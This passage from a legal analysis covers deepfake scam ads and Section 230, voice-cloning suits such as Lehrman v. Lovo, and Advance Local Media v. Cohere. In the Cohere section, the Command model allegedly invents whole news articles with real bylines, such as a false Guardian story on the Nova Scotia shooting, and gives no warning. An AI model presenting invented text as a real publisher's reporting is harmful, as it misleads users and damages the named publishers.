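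*Hepp*'s reading fits the words of the statute better. The practical argument for *CCBill* is stronger, because a website cannot easily follow a different publicity law for every state where someone might view a picture. But that concern is weaker for advertisements, since a platform chooses which states to show them in and charges for showing them.

The table shows how the disagreement affects an American version of Marsh and Tarn if a scammer uploads a finished deepfake advertisement.

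| Claim against the platform | Philadelphia (Third Circuit) | San Francisco (Ninth Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh's right of publicity | Section 230 does not apply | Section 230 applies |
| Marsh's false endorsement claim | Not settled, but *Hepp* helps her | Section 230 applied in *Suddeth* |
| Tarn's claim over its registered logo | Section 230 does not apply | Section 230 does not apply |

The middle row is the least certain. False endorsement is a federal claim, but Judge Seeborg held that the advisers in *Suddeth* were not relying on an established intellectual property right. He discussed this in only a few sentences, and a newsreader who has registered her name as a trademark might do better. A claim based on Tarn's logo avoids this problem, but the broadcaster would still have to show that the platform itself infringed the trademark or knowingly helped the scammer infringe it.

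Marsh would therefore prefer to sue in Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Delaware, the states in the Third Circuit, but she may not have the choice. Facebook accepted that a Pennsylvania court could hear Hepp's case. Reddit and Imgur objected, and the appeals court agreed with them because their business in the state had nothing to do with Hepp's photograph. Marsh would need to show a closer connection, such as that the platform sold the advertisement and delivered it to viewers in Pennsylvania. If she has a Facebook account, Meta can also cite its terms of service, which have long required users to bring most lawsuits against it in California. A judge who enforced those terms would send her case to California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

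Even in Philadelphia, getting past Section 230 only allows the case to proceed. Pennsylvania's publicity statute protects businesses that publish advertising unless they actually knew the use was unauthorised. Marsh should therefore report each advertisement and record the date, because she will have a much stronger claim over anything the platform shows after her report.

### How much the advertisements earn

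In May 2026, Santa Clara County Counsel (2026), the lawyer for the Californian county that includes much of Silicon Valley, sued Meta over scam advertisements. The county alleges that Meta found through its own tracking that it showed users up to 15 billion scam advertisements a day, and that Meta's annual revenue from them is about $7 billion.

That is about $19 million a day, or $800,000 an hour. The $200,000 award in the deterrence model would equal fifteen minutes of this revenue. A single newsreader's lawsuit could compensate her, but it would hardly affect whether Meta finds these advertisements worth carrying. A court order requiring stricter checks on advertisers, or a penalty for each advertisement, might affect that decision.

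The county also alleges in its *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) that since 2024 Meta has charged a higher price, known as a "penalty bid", to advertisers it identifies as probable scammers. If this is true, Meta already suspected these advertisers when it took their money, and a claimant could use that as evidence of knowledge. Meta could defend the higher price as a way to discourage them.

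The figures measure how often people saw the advertisements, so they do not show how quickly Meta removes a fake after a complaint. Forrest's experience is discouraging, though he is only one claimant. He had a special reporting channel from 2019, and his suit describes thousands of advertisements since then.

In September 2025 a judge allowed Facebook users to argue that Meta had broken its contract with them by failing to deal with fraudulent advertisements, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Calise, had lost about $49 on a car-engine kit. Judge Seeborg rejected contract claims in *Bouck* and *Suddeth* because he found no specific promise in Meta's terms. Meta has appealed in Calise's case. The National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) draws on Reuters investigations into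 the company's advertising revenue. The appeal may settle the disagreement between these rulings, but an impersonated newsreader who never clicked on the advertisement would gain little from a promise to protect users from fraud.

### Singapore and the European Union

Section 230 does not apply in foreign courts, so authorities elsewhere can impose duties directly on platforms. The Delhi High Court did this when it gave Meta and Google a timetable for handling Rajat Sharma's complaints.

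In September 2025 Singapore's police used a 2023 law on online crime to order Meta to act against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages that impersonated senior government officials. The measures they demanded included better facial recognition. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, and up to S$100,000 for each further day. Meta allegedly earns about S$1 million from scam advertisements worldwide in an hour, so the daily fines matter more than the initial one.

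This approach suits people whom scammers impersonate repeatedly. Meta can compare new advertisements with a list of known faces before anyone complains, and the victims do not have to sue. But the police chose whom to protect and started with officials, so a newsreader would have to persuade them to add her. Facial recognition alone also cannot distinguish a deepfake from a real interview or a satirical sketch.

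The European Union's highest court dealt with a different kind of impersonation in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. An anonymous user of a Romanian classifieds website had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

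The Court of Justice held that the website's operator shared responsibility for the woman's personal data under European privacy law. Before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive data, the operator must check whether the advertiser is the person described in it. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or there is another legal ground. The EU's own immunity for companies that host other people's content does not remove this duty.

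This goes much further than Judge Pitts's ruling, because the website had not helped to write anything. However, it may not apply to most investment scams. The judgment concerned sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, sex life or political opinions, and a deepfake in which Marsh recommends an investment probably contains none. If the deepfake instead showed her saying that a miracle drug cured her diabetes, the judgment might apply even though the story is false, since the Romanian advertisement was also false.

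## Lehrman v. Lovo: voice actors sue the maker of a voice-cloning tool

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, an AI company, for cloning their voices and selling the clones to its subscribers. Their complaint was more direct than that of Andrew Forrest, who has to show that Meta helped create somebody else's advertisement.

Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the actors' trademark and copyright claims but let several claims under New York law proceed. The judge had to assume that the actors' account was true, so the facts below are mostly allegations.

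### How Lovo got the voices

Lovo's software, Genny, turns written text into speech. In October 2019 a user of Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services, asked Sage to record some scripts. He told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside would hear the recordings. The actors say he was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. Sage received $400. In May 2020 a Lovo employee with an anonymous Fiverr account paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for academic research.

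In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had used Kyle Snow in advertisements and tutorials, and apparently as the software's default voice. It had also played Sage's real recording next to the clone of her voice in a pitch to investors.

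When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, the company acknowledged that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings. It said that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices, though the actors dispute the removal. Fiverr's standard terms let a buyer use a voice recording for most purposes, but the buyer must pay extra to use it in commercials, and Lovo conceded that it had not done so.

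In their first complaint, the actors also mentioned celebrity soundalikes on Lovo's website, with names such as "Barack Yo Mama" and "Cocoon O'Brien" (Brittain 2024). The 2025 ruling does not deal with those voices.

### Why the false endorsement claim failed

Lovo argued that the Lanham Act cannot protect a voice. Judge Oetken disagreed because courts had long allowed false endorsement claims over a celebrity's image, and he saw no reason to treat a voice differently. The actors did not have to be celebrities either, as long as people in their market might recognise them.

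A trademark has to identify for buyers where a product comes from, but the actors had not alleged facts showing that anyone treated either voice mainly as a brand. Clients hire Lehrman and Sage to read scripts, so the voice is the service they are buying. Lovo's subscribers were also buying a voice to read their scripts.

Greater fame would not necessarily have helped the actors. The judge relied on *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), in which the daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth sued a publisher for using photographs of him in a calendar. Ruth was widely recognised, but his daughters lost because the photographs were part of the calendar's content and didn't suggest that his family had made or approved it.

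The judge also worried that if the actors won, Sage could sue a newcomer to the business who naturally sounded similar, because the Lanham Act does not require a claimant to prove that the defendant meant to copy anyone. This is a good reason not to give actors a general trademark in how they sound, but a weaker one for excusing a company that deliberately cloned two particular people.

In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, Rebecca Tushnet, the law professor who commented on the *Bouck* ruling, welcomed this part of the decision. She thought celebrity advertisements were easier to reconcile with trademark law than the judge suggested, because the celebrity is selling an endorsement and the face or voice identifies whose endorsement it is.

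### Why the false advertising claim failed

The Lanham Act also prohibits false advertising, a claim that does not require a trademark. The actors had to show that Lovo's advertising misrepresented the nature, qualities or geographic origin of its product, and that the misrepresentation had injured them.

The actors argued that selling their voices under invented names was false. But Lovo had openly and accurately marketed the voices as AI clones of real actors. The actors also objected to Lovo's promise that subscribers would get full commercial rights. Judge Oetken held that even if this promise was false, it concerned licensing and so fell outside the federal definition of false advertising.

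The actors also had trouble linking their losses to any falsehood. Customers preferred the clones because they were cheaper than hiring an actor and nobody had to ask the actor's permission, and Lovo could have advertised both advantages truthfully.

### The New York claims that survived

New York's publicity statute, sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, prohibits anyone from using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The person does not have to be famous.

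Lovo's main argument concerned a 2021 amendment on digital replicas of dead people. Lovo said that if legislators had to mention replicas to protect the dead, they must have meant to leave the living unprotected. The judge thought it more likely that legislators left out living people because the law already covered them. New York's highest court had held in 2018, in a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video game, that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, though Lohan lost because the character was not recognisably her.

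The fictitious names did not protect Lovo, because the voices were still recognisable. The one-year time limit was a more serious obstacle for the actors. It normally runs from the first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material years before they sued. But a new publication can restart the period, and Genny keeps producing new recordings. Judge Oetken thought this might save the claim and left the question for later. A newsreader could also run into the time limit, since a clone may be on sale for years before she hears it.

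Tushnet doubted the publicity claim was worth as much as it seemed. She reads New York's cases as excluding the product itself from "trade", which would mean Lovo could sell the clones and be liable only for using them in advertising. It might have a defence for the advertising too, because a company can usually show people what a lawful product does. If she is right, the actors would have won the argument about cloning but could recover very little of the money Lovo made from the clones.

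The consumer-protection claims survived because of the same promise about commercial rights. New York's General Business Law prohibits deceptive business practices and is not limited to the Lanham Act's narrow list of subjects. A subscriber who used Kyle Snow in a commercial could be liable to Lehrman under section 51, so the subscriber had bought something less useful than Lovo described. Lehrman and Sage were not customers, but they could sue as competitors who had lost work. Tushnet questioned whether federal copyright law leaves room for such a claim.

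The contract claims were simpler. Lovo had agreed to limits on how it used the recordings and then allegedly ignored them. Lovo argued that the Fiverr messages left out important terms and did not identify all the parties. The judge found that the messages covered the recordings, the prices and the limits on use, and that a company can bind itself through an employee's screen name. A newsreader would rarely have this claim, because anyone who wants to clone Helen Marsh's voice can record her from the television without promising her anything.

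Copyright law helped the actors only a little. Sage could sue over the use of her actual recording in the investor pitch. The judge dismissed the claims about the clones' output because nobody owns copyright in the sound of a voice, and a new recording that imitates an old one does not infringe the old one's copyright. He let the actors rewrite their claim that Lovo had copied their recordings to train its software.

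### Lovo's own acts

The surviving claims all concern what Lovo itself did. It bought the recordings, made the clones, gave them names and sold access to them. The actors therefore did not need to prove secondary liability or find out what any subscriber had done with Kyle Snow. Their only claim about other people's acts, for contributory copyright infringement, failed because they had not shown that any subscriber copied a recording.

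This makes Lovo much easier to sue than most AI companies would be. If a scammer uploads thirty seconds of Marsh's bulletin to a general-purpose cloning tool, the scammer has chosen the voice and written the words. The developer may never have heard of her. *Cox v. Sony* addresses whether a company in that position is responsible for what its users make.

### The bankruptcy

Lehrman and Sage filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the training claim, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a record of the case on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He planned to hear that request on 16 June 2026 but did not, because Lovo filed for bankruptcy on 27 May.

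Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company and prevents creditors from enforcing earlier judgments. The judge stayed the case the next day, and no jury has considered whether Lovo broke the law.

Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate includes almost nothing for this lawsuit. Lehrman and Sage wanted to represent every actor whose voice Lovo had used without permission, and the company once advertised that it had built Genny from thousands of voices. If 1,000 actors shared all of Lovo's assets, each would get about $245 before legal fees, less than Lovo paid Sage for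 her recordings.

In the deterrence model, difficulty collecting damages is a problem with anonymous makers. Lovo was a known company with an address and lawyers, but the actors may still collect very little. A larger developer could pay, but a start-up that expects to run out of money anyway has less reason to fear a judgment.

### Midler, Waits and the imitation of famous singers

Advertisers were copying voices long before AI. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency, which had permission to use the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a company violates California common law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to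 sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits, who was known for refusing to appear in commercials, won a similar case over a Doritos radio advertisement in which a singer imitated his gravelly voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld about $2.4 million in damages, including $2 million to punish the defendants. It also confirmed that imitating a voice can be false endorsement under the Lanham Act, but it removed a separate $100,000 award for that claim because the jury had already compensated Waits for the same loss.

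Waits succeeded where Lehrman failed because radio listeners who recognised Waits's voice in the advertisement would think he had agreed to recommend a brand of crisps. A subscriber who picked Kyle Snow to narrate a training video was not trying to suggest that Lehrman recommended anything.

The two singers were also famous, unlike most voice actors, and *Midler* protects only widely known voices. New York's statute does not require fame, so it is more useful to someone like Sage. But *Waits* suggests that a well-known claimant may get a much larger award, particularly if a jury thinks the imitation was deliberate.

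### Does a newsreader's voice identify a source?

Advertisers often hire voice actors whom the audience will not recognise, but a newsreader is meant to be recognised. Marsh introduces herself by name, and her channel promotes her. Regular viewers who hear her voice from the next room know that the Tarn bulletin has started, who is speaking and which organisation stands behind the report.

One precedent is *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films* (2008). John Facenda, a Philadelphia television news anchor, also narrated American football films for many years. After his death, the company that made the films used a few seconds of his recorded voice in a programme promoting a video game. The appeals court for that region held that a voice can support a false endorsement claim, but it required a trial on whether viewers were likely to be confused. It upheld the ruling for his estate on the state publicity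 claim.

Even so, reading the news is Marsh's job, and a court that followed *Lovo* closely could say that her voice is also her product. The answer probably depends on what the defendant does with it. If a cloned Marsh recommends an investment scheme, she is close to Waits, because the fake works only if listeners think the recommendation is hers. The same is true of a false election report in her voice under the Tarn logo, where people believe the story because they trust the person who seems to be reading it. (She would still have to deal with the Lanham Act's commercial requirement.)

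Suppose instead that a developer cloned Marsh's voice and sold it as "Clara", a calm voice for audiobooks and museum guides. Most buyers would want Clara because it is easy to listen to. Some listeners might recognise Marsh, but the developer would not be using her reputation to vouch for anything, so her Lanham Act claim would closely resemble Lehrman's. Her claim under New York's publicity statute would be stronger.

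Marsh would also need evidence that the public associates the voice with her. Judge Oetken listed the usual kinds, including advertising expenditure, consumer surveys, press coverage and how long the claimant has been the only user. Tarn could play the voice to a sample of viewers, without pictures or a name, and ask who was speaking. Many people might identify a national newsreader this way, but few would probably identify a local radio reporter.

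People can transfer unregistered trademark rights. The judge gave the example of Jacques Cousteau, who left his rights to the Cousteau Society. The Society later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. If Marsh's contract gave Tarn the trademark rights in her voice, Tarn might be able to sue impersonators on her behalf, but it might also claim some control over her work for another channel.

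### Registering a voice or a catchphrase

Some performers have registered trademarks to try to strengthen their legal position. The US trademark office has accepted sounds for decades, including the broadcaster NBC's three-note chime. The boxing announcer Michael Buffer registered "Let's get ready to rumble", and more recently the actor Matthew McConaughey registered several short clips of himself, including a recording of his catchphrase, "Alright, alright, alright".

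If Marsh had a registration, a court would presume that her mark was valid, so she would not have to start by proving that her voice can be a mark. As with Tarn's logo, Section 230 also would not block her claim against a platform in California.

But a registration protects only a particular sound for particular services. If Marsh registered herself saying "Good evening, this is Tarn at Ten", she would have a claim against a scammer who copied the greeting, but one who cloned her voice to say something else could argue that the registration did not apply. Babe Ruth's daughters had this problem in *Pirone*. They had registered his name for playing cards and writing paper, and the court held that this did not give them rights in every photograph of him.

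Marsh could not register every sentence she might say, and an applicant must actually use a sound to identify goods or services. No court seems to have decided whether a registered clip protects a performer against an AI clone that says something new, so it is hard to know whether registrations like McConaughey's add much to the publicity rights he already had.

### Journalists who have sued AI companies

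David Greene, a former host at the American public broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI presenters. In *Greene v. Google* (Greene, 2026), he accuses the company of using his voice without permission to develop the product. He says the default male presenter has his tone, rhythm and mannerisms, and that he learned of the resemblance from journalists and users who thought they were hearing him.

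Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's side cites a forensic analysis with 53–60% confidence that his recordings were used to train the voice. That is weak evidence by itself, though Google may have to hand over better evidence as the case proceeds.

Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026 for unfair competition, unjust enrichment and violation of his right of publicity. Google moved the case to federal court, where it argued that his claims were about copied recordings and that copyright law displaced them. Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back in July, explaining in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that Greene's claims concern how the AI presenter sounds, and copyright does not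 cover a voice. Google had argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the imitating there, but Judge Breyer saw no relevant difference.

*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a state judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case in October. Greene still has to prove how Google made the voice. If Google hired an actor who happens to sound like him, he probably loses, because *Midler* requires deliberate imitation. If it chose or adjusted the voice to resemble his, the common-law claim looks strong. His claim under California's publicity statute may depend on whether Google used recordings of him, since Midler lost her statutory claim because the commercial used someone else's voice.

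The facts are simpler in the case of Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, because it is about names. The writing tool Grammarly offered paying users an "Expert Review" feature that attributed AI-generated comments to well-known writers, including Angwin and Stephen King. None of them appears to have agreed to this, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Angwin learned of the feature from another journalist's reporting and sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026).

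Angwin relies on the publicity laws of New York and California. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes her as writing that she would normally call for new legislation, but that an old law could suffice here. Her case avoids the problem that defeated Lehrman's trademark claim, because a subscriber who asks for Angwin's advice cares whose advice it is. Superhuman might answer that it offered feedback "inspired" by these writers and did not claim they wrote it.

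According to ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists names without consent*, Superhuman's chief executive announced that the company would disable the feature, which had allegedly been running since August 2025. Bad publicity may have influenced that decision as much as the lawsuit did. Angwin wants to represent the other writers too. No court has publicly ruled yet on whether Superhuman broke the law.

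In August 2026 Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss similar suits by audiobook narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Unlike Lovo, both companies could easily pay a large judgment.

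## Advance Local Media v. Cohere: invented articles under real newspapers' names

Fourteen news publishers say that Command, a family of language models from the Canadian company Cohere, generated whole fake articles and attributed them to The Guardian and other real newspapers. Julia Angwin similarly objects that Grammarly's software put her name on advice she never gave.

The publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes, Politico and the Toronto Star, sued Cohere in federal court in New York in February 2025. Most of their case is about copyright. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims and part of the copyright case, but Judge Colleen McMahon (2025) refused on 13 November in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. The publishers knew whom to sue, and Cohere could probably pay a judgment, since it was reportedly valued at $5.5 billion when the case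 began.

### How a model invents an article

A language model is trained on a fixed collection of text. It has no information about later events, and it may retain only the rough content of an article in that collection. Many companies therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches the web or a database and gives the model the documents it finds. On Cohere's chat page, users could choose "Use Tools", which could turn on web search, or "Just Chat", which made the model answer only from its training.

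Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025) describes one problem when Command's search is on and another when it is off. With search on, Command often gave users the text of real articles, including some behind a paywall, which is a matter for copyright law. So is an example in the judge's opinion that could be mistaken for an invented article. When someone asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly copied eight of ten paragraphs, with very minor changes, from an article the New Yorker had really published.

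With search off, Command often invented the article a user had asked for. The publishers' investigators requested a Guardian article from 7 October 2024 about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel returning to the site a year later. Command produced a story about a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada. It dated the story 29 June 2022 and named Luke Harding, a real Guardian journalist, as the author. In the story, Tom Bagley, who was actually killed in the shooting, returned to the scene with other survivors and said that the pain would never leave.

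An attentive reader might have noticed that the 2022 story marked the first anniversary of a 2020 shooting. But it had a byline, a plausible headline and details such as a burning police car in Bagley's driveway, and Command did not warn the user that it had made anything up.

Copyright gives The Guardian little help against a story like this, because the paper does not own words it never wrote. Its complaint is about the use of its name, as The Washington Post's was when Doppelganger's operators put invented news under the Post's masthead. Unlike Doppelganger's operators, though, nobody at Cohere chose the story.

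### Did Cohere use the names in commerce?

The publishers sued for infringement of their registered trademarks and for false designation of origin under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. Courts apply the same test to both claims. Cohere did not dispute that the newspapers' names were valid trademarks, so the publishers avoided the problem that defeated Lehrman and Sage, who could not show that anyone treated their voices as a brand.

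Cohere argued first that it had not used the names in commerce. It said its customers buy access to a model, not particular answers. It also pointed out that each answer goes to a single user, unlike a product label or an advertisement.

Judge McMahon considered whether Cohere had displayed the names to consumers in connection with a commercial transaction. The publishers alleged that it had, because the names appeared in the free trial of its chat service, which Cohere offers to attract paying customers. The judge treated this as advertising. She also accepted that false attribution could reduce the publishers' traffic and subscriptions, since a user who trusts Command's version has less reason to visit the newspaper's website.

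The advertising argument may be harder to sustain later in the case. The investigators typed The Guardian's name themselves, and Cohere did not select it to promote anything. According to The Canadian Press' *Cohere asks US court to toss complaint from media alleging copyright infringement*, Cohere says the software they tested was a demonstration for developers and not one of its products.

The publishers may have a better argument based on Cohere's pricing. The company charges smaller businesses for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) in both the question and the answer. Cohere therefore earns money when one of these customers receives an invented article, and it earns more when the article is longer. The publishers made this point in their complaint, but the judge mentioned the pricing only in her account of the facts.

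Cohere relied on *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com* (2005), a case about software that showed pop-up advertisements when people visited a contact-lens seller's website. The software company won because its advertisements never displayed the seller's trademark, whereas Command's answers displayed the newspapers' names. Cohere also said its business customers use the model privately. The judge replied that using a trademark inside a company's own software does not excuse infringement, as an appeals court had held in *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009).

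### Was any real reader confused?

The publishers' investigators generated all the invented articles in the complaint by using Command. Cohere said in its motion that the complaint offered "a deafening nothing" about real users, according to BetaKit's *Outcome of copyright case against Cohere uncertain but likely “precedent-setting”*. Cohere also argued that no genuine customer would use Command this way.

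Judge McMahon relied on the investigators at this stage. Courts have long accepted test purchases as evidence against sellers of counterfeit goods, and a publisher has no other way to see what a chatbot tells its users. The publishers therefore did not need to find a confused reader before suing.

Federal courts in New York usually weigh eight factors to assess the likelihood of confusion. The judge thought this unnecessary because the names in Command's answers were indistinguishable from the publishers' own.

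She also found confusion plausible based on the facts the publishers alleged. Several publishers had publicly licensed their work to other AI companies. OpenAI, for example, has permission to use Business Insider and Politico articles in ChatGPT's answers. A Command user might reasonably assume that Cohere had a similar agreement and that the article was therefore genuine.

This part of the reasoning becomes more persuasive as licensing deals become more common. But many people now know that chatbots make things up, and Cohere's business users may be especially likely to check. The two sides could test this by showing typical users Command's answer about Nova Scotia in a survey and asking who wrote it.

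### Attribution and nominative fair use

Trademark law lets people use a brand's name to talk about the brand. A garage can advertise that it repairs Volvos, and a chatbot can say that The Guardian reported something. American lawyers call this nominative fair use. Cohere said its use of the newspapers' names qualified, because Command had named each one only to identify the article the user wanted.

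In Advance Local Media's *Publishers’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the publishers responded with the example of a request to Command for an article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. If Command had replied that it did not have access to the article, they said, its use of the newspaper's name would have been fair. Instead, Command produced an invented article, introduced with the words "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram." By Cohere's logic, they argued, a company could put the Chanel name on someone else's handbag and say it was only identifying the bag, though incorrectly.

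The judge agreed about the handbag and doubted that nominative fair use applied. But she left the decision for later because it depends on facts that the parties have not yet proved. Cohere has kept the argument in its formal answer to the lawsuit, which lists "Trademark Fair Use" and "No Trademark Use" among its defences, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cohere files answer to Advance Local Media’s Complaint* (2025).

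A wholly invented article is the easiest case for the publishers. Cohere's attribution argument is much stronger if a model accurately summarises a real Guardian article but adds one quotation that nobody said, because the newspaper's name then refers mostly to something it did publish. If courts treated every such mistake as infringement, AI companies might stop naming their sources. That would hurt publishers too. The Atlantic and Vox Media, for example, require attribution when ChatGPT uses their articles.

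### *Dastar* and "communicative products"

Cohere's broadest argument was that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a chatbot's answers. It relied on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had edited a television series about the Second World War after its copyright expired and sold the result as its own videos without crediting the original. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means the company that produced the physical videos, not the author of the ideas or words in them. Otherwise, the owner of an expired copyright could use trademark law to keep controlling the work.

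Dastar had sold someone else's work as its own, which lawyers call reverse passing off. The publishers accuse Cohere of ordinary passing off, because Command's text appeared under their names. Cohere denied using the publishers' names to pass anything off as theirs, but Judge McMahon replied that this was exactly what they alleged. She called it "a classic passing-off claim" and held that nothing in *Dastar* prevents such a claim.

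She was probably right about *Dastar*. The Guardian is not trying to control the reuse of something it once published, so its claim would not create a perpetual copyright. Cohere could still distribute the Nova Scotia story under its own name.

Cohere also raised free-speech concerns, which the judge did not discuss. The publishers relied on *Jack Daniel's*, which narrowed the *Rogers* defence, and on a remark in *Rogers* that book buyers, like buyers of canned peas, have a right not to be misled about the product's source.

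### Whether an error can be passing off

The publishers' brief quotes Cohere as calling the false attributions "nothing more than an error". This objection has some force, because people usually think of passing off as deliberate deception. The maker of the fake Tarn bulletin chose Helen Marsh because viewers trust her, but nobody at Cohere wanted a false story about Nova Scotia. Invented articles also hurt Cohere's business, since it advertises "verifiable answers".

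But the legal test is whether people are likely to be confused, and a defendant's good faith is only one of the eight factors. Under English law, too, a trader can commit passing off without meaning to. Suppose a customer of a struggling bank asks a chatbot for Tarn's latest report on the bank. The chatbot invents a bulletin in which Tarn announces that the bank has failed, and she sells her shares in it at a loss. Neither she nor Tarn would have been worse off if a forger had written the same bulletin.

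Cohere could also have predicted this kind of error. The publishers quote co-founder Ivan Zhang as saying that hallucinations (a model's inventions) are "actually a feature, not a bug" in models without retrieval. Zhang may have meant that invention is useful for creative writing, but the remark still makes it hard for Cohere to say that the invented articles surprised it.

Intent matters more when a court decides how much the defendant should pay. The Supreme Court held in *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020) that a trademark owner can recover an infringer's profits without proving wilful infringement, but that the infringer's state of mind is still an important consideration. If the publishers prove that Cohere used counterfeit marks, they can instead ask for statutory damages of up to $200,000 for each mark and type of goods or services, or up to $2 million if the use was wilful.

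Under the lower limit, an award for ten newspaper names used on one type of service would be at most $2 million, less than 0.04% of Cohere's reported value. The copyright claims involve far more money, since the publishers list more than 4,100 articles and ask for up to $150,000 for each, a maximum of more than $615 million.

An injunction against false attribution might therefore be worth more to the publishers than trademark damages. Cohere could probably comply without building a new model. Its software could check whether it had retrieved the requested article and, if not, include a notice in Command's answer. *Citation frustration part II*, the law firm Reed Smith's advice to companies that build or use AI, recommends showing a publisher's name only when retrieval confirms that the text matches the source.

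An established company like Cohere has good reason to obey such an order. It can't easily reopen under another name the way the fake Kimmel channels did, and its customers want accurate answers.

### How far the ruling reaches

Judge McMahon ruled only on a motion to dismiss, and no court has found that Cohere misled anyone. As far as the complaint shows, the only person who saw each invented article was an investigator testing the software. Doppelganger's operators, by contrast, bought advertisements to bring readers to their fake articles.

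A small audience does not necessarily defeat a trademark claim, but it could reduce the damages and make an injunction seem less urgent. Cohere's records may be the best evidence of how often real users ask for a named article with web search off. If users have made thousands of such requests, Cohere will find it hard to dismiss the investigators' tests as artificial, but if they have made almost none, the publishers will have difficulty proving that Command has harmed their reputations.

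The ruling also offers publishers much less help against people who create fakes deliberately. Suppose that a propagandist asks Command for a false article in the style of The Guardian. The propagandist knows that the result is fake, so Command has not confused its user. Readers become confused only when the propagandist publishes the article. To hold Cohere responsible for that, The Guardian would probably need secondary liability. (The judge also let the publishers' claims of contributory copyright infringement proceed, under case law that predates the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*.)

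The two sides have since been exchanging evidence. *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their newsrooms. Cohere might use these policies to challenge the publishers' claim that their names stand for carefully reported and fact-checked work. That claim would be weaker if some of them publish AI-written text with little checking.

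Either side can ask the judge to decide claims without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. The deadline for those requests is 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026).

### Other publishers' trademark claims

*Cited and Indicted* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Thompson Coburn, calls the trademark ruling the most novel part of the *Cohere* decision, although the judge described the theory as classic. Both descriptions are fair, since the publishers are bringing an old claim against a new kind of defendant. Several other publishers have made similar claims against AI companies.

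In September 2025, Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes a reply. Britannica (2025) alleges that Perplexity shows invented text alongside the two companies' trademarks. If the allegation is true, turning on web search does not reliably prevent false attribution.

The same two companies sued OpenAI about six months later. According to Reed Smith, they object to omissions as well as inventions. They say that ChatGPT leaves out or changes parts of their entries while appearing to reproduce them, so users think they are reading the complete text. This claim is harder to win because every summary omits something, and a court would have to decide when an omission makes the publisher's name misleading. An answer presented as a full quotation of a dictionary entry but missing one of the definitions would be a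 stronger example than an ordinary summary.

Britannica and Merriam-Webster also accuse OpenAI of trademark dilution, which means weakening a famous name's distinctiveness or harming its reputation. The owner does not have to prove that anyone was confused. This could help when users know that a chatbot makes mistakes, because repeated nonsense under Britannica's name might damage the name even if most users doubted each answer. But dilution law protects only names that the general public widely recognises, which probably includes Britannica but not a small local newspaper.

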